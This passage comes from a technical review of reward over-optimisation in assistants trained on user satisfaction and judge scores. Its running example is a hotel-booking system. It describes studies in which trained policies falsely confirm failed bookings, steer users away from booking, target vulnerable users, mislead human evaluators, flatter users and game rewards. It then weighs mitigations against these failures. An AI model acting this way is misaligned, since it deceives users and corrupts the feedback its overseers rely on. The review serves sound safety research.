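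The *DailyDialog* study compared people's replies only with those of finished models, so it can't show whether the policy improved before it got worse. A booking system could easily have both failures. The policy can already write the completed booking, so a judge that penalises the repeated question can bring a real improvement. If the user asks whether the hotel has a lift and the database doesn't include this, training can't give the policy the answer, and the judge may reward a confident guess.

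An average over all conversations can hide the second failure. Suppose training raises users' true satisfaction by 0.3 points on the 70% of turns where the policy can produce a better reply, and lowers it by 0.5 points on the other 30%. Average satisfaction still rises by 0.06 points, so developers would see a small improvement unless they scored the two kinds of turn separately.

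## When a satisfied rating is not what people want

A more accurate judge would resist many of the tricks that policies learned in those experiments, but it would not close the gap between users' ratings and what serves them. The error in a score has two parts:

score − benefit = (score − rating) + (rating − benefit).

"Rating" means the rating the user would give at the end of the chat, and "benefit" means how well the reply serves the user in the long run, measured on the same scale. The judge's prediction error is the difference between its score and the rating, and the rating error is the difference between the rating and the benefit. Benefit has no agreed measure, but for a hotel booking, the rating a guest would give after the stay is a reasonable substitute. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the two errors.

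| Reply | Judge's score | Rating at the end of the chat | Rating after the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty booking | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest reply (hotel full) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| False confirmation (hotel full) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the language model predicted satisfaction perfectly, the chatty booking's score would fall to 4, but the false confirmation would still score 5, two points more than the honest reply. PPO would therefore still train the policy to give false confirmations.

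### Preferred more often, satisfying less often

The trial at the Chinese internet company Tencent described in *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) mostly shows prediction error. The researchers started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with extra training in Chinese and English, and collected nine replies to each of 18,500 prompts. ChatGPT compared the replies in pairs, in both orders, giving its reasons before its scores. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

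About 20 annotators then judged replies to 240 new Chinese prompts in 12 categories, such as open questions, summaries, maths and safety, without knowing which model had written each reply. They chose the better of two replies, and separately marked each reply as satisfying or unsatisfying. A satisfying reply had to be honest, harmless and useful, so the satisfaction rate measures whether replies did what the prompt required more than how pleased people felt.

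| Policy | Satisfying replies out of 240 | Satisfaction rate | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 151 | 62.92% | |
| ChatGPT's labels, early in training | 150 | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| ChatGPT's labels, middle | 140 | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| ChatGPT's labels, late | 131 | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Hybrid labels, middle | 156 | 65.00% | 56.87% |

By the middle of training on ChatGPT's labels, annotators preferred the new policy 58% of the time, apparently counting ties as half a win, even though the satisfaction rate had fallen by 4.58 percentage points.

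Li and colleagues explain that training improved the policy's style but made it less correct. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the policy gave the right answer before and after training, but after training it also showed the working, and it won the comparison. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained policy added a long, inaccurate interpretation of the poem, so annotators marked the reply unsatisfying.

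The researchers traced the problem to ChatGPT's preferences. They had people check 500 pairs from each main type of prompt, leaving out ties.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy of ChatGPT's labels | Accuracy of hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Maths | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

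ChatGPT's preferences on multiple-choice questions were no better than chance (50%). It tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers, whether or not they were right.

For maths and multiple-choice questions, hybrid labelling starts with ChatGPT comparing each reply's final answer with a known correct one. Every correct reply ranks above every wrong one, and ChatGPT then compares the reasoning in the correct replies. The reward model isn't trained on pairs of wrong replies, because ChatGPT can't rank those sensibly. The cost of labelling nine replies rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Li and colleagues also added about 1,000 pairs in which a harmless reply was preferred to a harmful one that the policy had written.

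With hybrid labels, the trained policy gave 5 more satisfying replies than the starting model, a rise of 2.08 points, and people still preferred its replies. With ChatGPT's labels, it gave 11 fewer. If we treat the replies as independent samples, each change has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so chance could explain either. Standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding are better evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four of them had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with ChatGPT's labels, but was still 47.3 with hybrid ones. It fell later in training with both.

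It is less clear why hybrid labelling worked. The policy trained on ChatGPT's labels declined most on classification, extraction, rewriting, summaries and reasoning. Hybrid labelling did not change the labels for those tasks, yet the policy trained on hybrid labels recovered about two thirds of the decline there. On maths, where the labels improved by 24 points, the satisfaction rate was 25% for all three policies. Li and colleagues suggest that better labels make training more stable overall.

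The same annotators gave both preferences and satisfaction ratings, and the two moved in opposite directions. Even a perfect judge would have helped here only if it had predicted the right one. In a preference comparison, choosing between two correct replies on style counts the same as choosing a correct reply over a wrong one.

### A booking assistant that hid its failures

In a simulation, researchers can remove prediction error by using the simulated user's own rating as the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) does this for four kinds of conversation, including one in which an assistant books hotels, flights, restaurants and events.

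A copy of Llama 3 8B plays the user, who asks for a booking and supplies the details. The assistant calls a booking tool, which always returns an error that the user can't see. The same copy also rates the assistant's replies from 1 to 10, and the expected score is the reward. The assistant's policy started as another copy of the model, which already had safety training.

Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from unpaired examples of good and bad replies, rather than PPO. In each round, the policy held new conversations, and the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. In early experiments, a simpler method that only imitated the top-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly. The incentive comes from the ratings, so a policy trained with PPO would probably respond to it too,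 but the researchers didn't test that.

The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the tool's error, and within a few rounds the policy largely stopped mentioning it. Often it falsely told the user that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if the tool had not failed.

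The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations that it classified as harmful. They gave it each conversation, including the tool's error, and instructed it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. After filtering, the policy no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

A policy can also learn bad behaviour that very few users reward. In another of the four settings, users talked to the assistant about problems such as gambling or smoking, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. When only 2% of users did this, the policy learned to encourage the habit in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Background notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other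 users, the policy learned to tell the two groups apart even when the only clue was their favourite colour. Standard tests for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference between the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users and the original model.

The booking simulation is unrealistic in parts, as Williams and colleagues accept. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and a language model may be a poor imitation of a customer. But they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how common it would be, and they argue that a small minority of exploitable users may be enough for it to emerge.

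The argument about a small minority is based on the conversations about personal problems, so it doesn't directly support the booking result. But the booking result doesn't depend on an unusual minority, because no user can see the tool's error. It depends only on people rating "your room is booked" higher than "the booking failed" when they believe whichever message they get, and this is hard to doubt.

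Rarer failures would weaken the incentive without removing it. Suppose the tool failed in 1% of conversations and users gave honest reports of failure their lowest ratings. Nearly all of those reports would fall in the bottom sixteenth (6.25%), and training would discourage them. A more serious omission is that real customers come back to complain. A developer who added those complaints to the reward would be training on a different reward from the one in this experiment.

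The same training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters much more harmful, so the behaviour isn't limited to Llama.

### More convincing without being more correct

Experiments with paid human evaluators, rather than users, have found something similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs.

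For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots, and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

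The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before PPO | Wrong outputs approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
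| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before training. When arguing for wrong answers, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct outputs, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

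In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Carroll, who helped lead the study with simulated users, accepts that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and the criticism is only about how far this experiment demonstrates it.

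Chandna and colleagues fixed the version with the general reward by giving both models the full stories, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance, so the full stories were essential for learning the right answers.

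They did not repeat the human evaluation or repair the task-specific and programming versions. The evaluators did approve more wrong outputs, but the story results probably exaggerate what ordinary RLHF would do.

The criticism is less reassuring for booking systems than it seems. The judge that Hu and colleagues used is given only the conversation, much like a reward model that isn't given the story.

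### Thumbs and hearts in production

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI gave no measurements separating the effects of these changes. It still considers the ratings useful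 in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The problem got through testing partly because users liked the new model. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to users' positive signals. Thumbs ratings were used in both the reward and the A/B testing, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

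Meta has published detailed figures from a similar reward. Users of its Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a different weight in each version. They used repeated best-of-four sampling with a KL penalty, not PPO. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

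| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in predicted hearts | Change in actual hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts went up as intended, but by less than the reward model predicted. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score was a good predictor of the actual change in hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

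Hearts were a flawed reward because people often leave one as a friendly end to a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward. In a booking system, this could cut necessary questions as well as needless ones.

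The 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Nearly all replies still got no reaction, so we can't tell from the trial how most users felt. The helpfulness scores also came from a reward model, not people. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which have little in common with booking a room. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

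### How much people want agreement

Human comparisons show a milder preference for flattery than these episodes might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far replies in three collections of human preferences agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 99 test cases, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts 93% of the time.

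| Source of the preferences | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant conversations | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People tended to prefer agreement in all three, but often most clearly when the user was right. The preference also depended a lot on who was choosing and what they had been asked to do. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. The annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries and worked on a project about diverse values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points.

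A judge's instructions can make the trained model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges whose criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, so a typical satisfaction prompt might have a smaller effect.

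An average preference can still hide a few serious cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. For each kind of distortion, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

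The ratings depended on whether users had noticed the harm. They were below average when there was evidence that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. They were high when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users went on believing them. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the study can't show that the assistant's replies caused the high ratings. Even so, a reward that predicted these ratings perfectly would have favoured some of the most harmful conversations.

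### When satisfaction is a good target

Despite these problems, the case for using satisfaction as a target is strong. Users know things that no database records, such as whether a hotel by the station suits them or whether they would prefer a shorter reply. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Task success is also an incomplete measure, because a booking can match every detail a customer mentioned and still be one they dislike. In a test like MultiWOZ, a written goal determines success, but real customers arrive without one and often change their minds.

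Satisfaction and success often agree, as they did in Siro and colleagues' film conversations and Ultes's simulations. People also preferred the assistants that Lee and colleagues trained on AI feedback. Hearts may carry some information about lasting satisfaction. Among new Meta AI users, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

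Most of this agreement comes from replies that nobody had optimised very hard. These examples suggest that it is most likely to hold after training when users can see the outcome before they rate it.

| What the assistant does | What the user knows at the end of the chat | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again which area the user wants | They have already answered | Falls at once |
| Confirms Tuesday instead of Monday | The reply contains the wrong day | Falls if they notice |
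| Invents a reference number | Nothing seems wrong | Falls only after they arrive |
| Doesn't mention that the room is non-refundable | Nothing seems wrong | Falls only if they have to cancel |
| Agrees that five minutes is enough to change trains, when it isn't | They hear what they hoped to hear | May rise until they miss the train |

Satisfaction scores are therefore a good way to correct the repeated question, but a poor way to correct the invented reference number, because users can't see the error and the harm comes later. With the advice about trains, users also want to be agreed with, which can make the wrong reply more popular than the right one.

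Asking for ratings after the result helps with delayed harm only if enough of them arrive. Using the scores from the start of this section, if a share q of ratings comes after the stay and the rest at the end of the chat, the false confirmation averages 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, and the honest reply averages 3 + q. The honest reply scores higher only when q is above 40%. If a quarter of ratings came late, the false confirmation would still average 4 and the honest reply 3.25. Angry guests may be more likely than contented ones to answer a survey, which would lower the threshold.

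Collecting ratings later doesn't help if the user never finds out the assistant was wrong. If the assistant mistakenly says the cheaper rooms are taken, a guest may book an expensive one, enjoy the stay and give a rating of 5.

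## What reduces over-optimisation, and by how much

Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping training early, or by changing the judge, the reward or the way the policy learns. Each remedy has helped in at least one experiment, but most have failed in another. The best measurements come from general assistants, summaries, factual questions and mathematics, so the effects on a booking system could be larger or smaller.

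### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints of the policy during training and keep the best one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve GSM8K problems and judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to what the same training achieved with rewards based on the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with assertions of their own correctness. Keeping an earlier checkpoint would have preserved nearly all the improvement, but it would not have fixed the judge's weakness. It would not have helped in Zhou's experiment with a policy that answered without reasoning, because that policy never improved.

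The training judge's scores can't reliably show which checkpoint is best, and those of a closely related judge aren't much better. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated policies with two models, only one of which had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models used in training. The other detected more cases of policies getting worse as they moved away from the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a separate judge for this reason, but judges from different companies also share mistakes. Human ratings and checks of whether the system made the right booking are safer.

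An average can also conceal serious damage to one type of request. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on, but still named nearly all the present-day ones. This change was not visible in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. A booking policy could similarly stop handling requests for guesthouses or Sunday trains, so developers should check results separately for each type of request.

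For the hotel example, a workable schedule for 1,000 PPO updates might look like this.

| When | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Judge's score, KL divergence, average and longest reply | The score rises along with a jump in length or divergence |
| Every 100 updates | Booking success in 500 simulated conversations; false confirmations in another 300 where the hotel is full | Success falls at two checkpoints in a row, or false confirmations increase |
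| At four promising checkpoints | 200 blind human comparisons with the supervised model's replies | People prefer a later checkpoint less often than an earlier one |
| After choosing one | 200 new comparisons and 300 new full-hotel conversations | The results are much worse than in the first round |

The simulated users would work from written goals, as the tourists in MultiWOZ did, and a program would compare the final booking with the goal. The human raters shouldn't know which model wrote which reply, but they should see the booking record. Otherwise they may reward false confirmations too.

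Small changes in these figures mean little. If 80% of 500 conversations succeed, the margin of error is 3.5 points. Even if the policy gives no false confirmations in 300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Two hundred comparisons are enough to detect a 60% win rate over the supervised model, but not to tell a checkpoint at 58% from one at 62%. When two checkpoints are that close, the earlier one is usually safer.

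The last round of ratings corrects for luck in the first. If four checkpoints all had a true win rate of 55%, the best of them would score about 58.6% on average in the first round. The whole schedule takes 1,000 comparisons, which would cost $670 at the price Lee and colleagues estimated for labelling summaries. Checking booking records would make the work slower and more expensive.

### Using several judges

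If judges make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower the reward when the models disagree.

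The table applies these methods to the full hotel, with invented scores from five judges.

| Reply | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.20 | 3 | 3.12 |
| False confirmation, one low score | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.40 | 2 | 3.68 |
| False confirmation, no low score | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 5.00 |

When only one of the five judges detects the false confirmation, ranking replies by their lowest score is the only method that puts the honest reply first. The variance penalty would also do so if its weight were above 0.94 instead of 0.5. When all five judges make the same mistake, no way of combining their scores can help.

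To imitate disagreement between human raters, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels in some experiments. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold reward by up to about 30% without this noise and up to about 75% with it. The pessimistic methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The pessimistic ensemble methods reduced it but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. The ensembles therefore let the policy move further from the reference model before its replies got worse.

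Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made several reward models from each. Ensembles of reward models built from different language models did better than ensembles built from a single one. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, choosing by the average score of five reward models from different language models beat the supervised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, so the figures may overstate the benefit to people. In helpful dialogue, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but they did not differ significantly from each other in best-of-n sampling.

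Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some errors. About 8% of the replies in the human preference data for helpful dialogue were lists, compared with roughly 50% of replies after PPO. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. A booking policy trained on a similar reward might leave out the reference number.

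A simple calculation shows why averaging can't remove shared errors. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more judges can't reduce it by more than half. Averaging doesn't reduce the systematic bias that all the judges share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that maximises the judges' average score, including any shared bias.

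Ensemble members may share errors even more often on replies far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members score borderline replies differently, which reveals their uncertainty, but can all extend the same mistaken pattern to very unusual replies. PPO can move the policy towards those unusual replies.

Recent tests with language-model judges support this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, including the policy itself, which made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed after long training. Yue and Vance found that when one of their judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Training on a majority vote of five judges made the two models refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

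Training without a judge worked better in that experiment. The researchers rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions, these models did about as well as those trained with the correct answers, and they refused to answer only about one in ten of the questions about former-state capitals. This method suits questions with short, fixed answers, but it wouldn't work for checking hotel availability, because agreement among a model's samples doesn't show whether a hotel is full.

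Using five judges also multiplies the number of judge calls by five, from 320,000 to 1.6 million in the earlier example. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation needed for trained reward models by putting three small output layers on one shared network. The gold reward was similar to that with three separate models. However, outputs from a shared network may have more mistakes in common, and a prompted judge has no output layers that developers can copy in this way.

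### Retraining the judge on new replies

Developers can also collect new ratings of the policy's latest replies, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the gain in gold reward is

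k × (d/k) × [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The first part is the gain with a single reward model, so retraining adds b·d·log k. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and a divergence of 7.4 nats, the gain rises from 1.36 with one reward model to 2.30 with two and 3.24 with four. The added term doesn't contain a, so retraining doesn't reduce the loss from random noise in the scores.

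The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Both assumptions are optimistic. a would probably shrink in later rounds because the easiest improvements come first, and a new reward model may have subtler errors that are harder to correct. Under the formula, the highest possible gain is k·b·exp(a/b − 1), so ten rounds would allow ten times the gain of one, or 13.6 standard deviations in the example. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail when k is large, and they didn't test it. The estimate supports retraining a few times, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

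How much retraining helps also depends on where the new labels come from. If the same prompted judge supplies them, the reward model keeps the judge's errors. A judge that already scores every new reply, like Hu and colleagues', would benefit only from new human ratings, perhaps added to its prompt as examples.

Rentschler and Roberts show that updating the judge without new information can achieve little. In one version of their experiment, the judge was always the latest copy of the policy, while in another it stayed frozen. The two versions gave similar results, and it was the updated judge that the policy later exploited. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

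*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts at web tasks. According to the survey, this is a way to address the root cause of reward hacking, but keeping judges reliable under sustained training is still an open problem.

### Checking facts as well as satisfaction

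A booking system has an advantage over most chatbots because a program can look up whether a booking exists. Developers can use this check to override the judge's satisfaction score, giving the lowest score, 1, to any confirmation that conflicts with the booking record.

In the earlier full-hotel example with β = 0.2, lowering the false confirmation's score from 4 to 1 reduces its optimal probability from 89% to about 2 in a million. Lowering the score by only one point would tie it with the honest reply, so the policy would still give the false confirmation 5% of the time, as the supervised model did. The hybrid labels in the Tencent trial avoided such ties by ranking every correct answer above every wrong one.

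When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answers to just 10% of the mathematics problems used in training, accuracy no longer collapsed. With answers to only 1%, it fell slightly.

It is surprising that checking only 1% of problems worked, since an exploit would still have succeeded on the other 99%. Part of the explanation may be that the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". If giving the judge the answer lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.0001, the reward drops from −0.1 to −9.2, so a few checked problems can have a large influence on training. Satisfaction scores have no such extremes, and looking up a booking takes very little compute, so developers might as well check every confirmation.

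The check can fail if the program doesn't recognise a confirmation. If it looks only for reference numbers, the policy could learn to write "You're all set for Monday!" without giving a number. The check also can't catch a wrong answer about something the database doesn't record, such as whether the hotel has a lift. In the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, filtering out lies led the policy to talk users out of booking instead. Developers should therefore also measure how many possible bookings the system completes.

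Rubrics extend this approach to qualities that only a language model can check. The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the reply meets:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss with easy ones.

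Suppose a booking rubric gives 2 points for agreeing with the booking record, and 1 each for stating the dates, giving a reference number and being friendly. The false confirmation misses the first criterion but still gets 3 of the 5 points. A friendly, honest reply that doesn't repeat the dates also gets 3, for accuracy and friendliness. The paper considers grouping criteria so that a reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If accuracy and friendliness form one group worth 3 points, the honest reply keeps its 3 and the false confirmation falls to 2.

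Rubrics can also omit things that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare a policy before and after training. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they didn't have the rubric. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. This is consistent with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which rubrics failed.

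Two newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its replies to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. Developers could use both, but randomly hiding the booking check would be a mistake, because false confirmations would sometimes go unpunished.

### Length penalties and bounded rewards

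Long replies are such a common exploit that many developers penalise length directly. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a penalty that begins when an answer passes a certain length and grows with every extra word until it levels off at −1.

A length penalty can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the replies, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. A booking assistant trained with such a penalty might leave out "I'll need to check" or the warning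 that a room is non-refundable.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of replies can't distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward of every reply in the collection. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to tell the difference. They advise training policies on the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in those policies' replies.

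A policy can exploit a strict length limit if the judge sees only the text within the limit. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video-search system that rewrote users' queries. The reward ignored everything after a certain number of tokens, so the policy could exceed that limit without penalty. It also filled the permitted space with several guesses at what the user wanted. The developers fixed this by reducing the reward for long rewrites and reducing it further for any that hit the limit.

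Another option is to limit how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the reward model's score with

σ(score of the policy's reply − score of a reference reply),

where σ is the logistic function. Going from equal scores to a one-point lead raises this reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from a four-point lead to a five-point lead raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. The policy therefore gains little by chasing extreme scores.

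The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the data and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its replies with the supervised model's. The table gives some of the results.

| Reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Reply length relative to supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Clipped to a range around the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
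| Reward model with a separate output for length | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
| One reward model made by averaging several models' parameters | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Logistic function of the lead over a reference reply | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The method designed to separate length from quality produced the longest replies. Averaging the parameters of several reward models worked well, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

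Most developers would gain less than the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% suggests. Ordinary PPO's win rate was 0.1% because training had completely broken the model by the final checkpoint, which the researchers evaluated instead of the best one. Increasing the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped. The advantage was smaller with GRPO, which has no value model for extreme rewards to destabilise. The bounded reward still kept the policy near its best for longer, so exactly when training stopped mattered less.

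Satisfaction scores are already bounded, so a booking system has less to gain from bounding the reward further. Applying the logistic function to the scores in the full-hotel example, with the honest reply as the reference, reduces the one-point gap to 0.23. At β = 0.2, the optimal probability of the false confirmation falls from 89% to 14%. But a better reply with the same score and starting probability would also fall to 14%, so bounding the reward slows the learning of real improvements as well as the exploitation of errors.

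### A critic that argues with the policy

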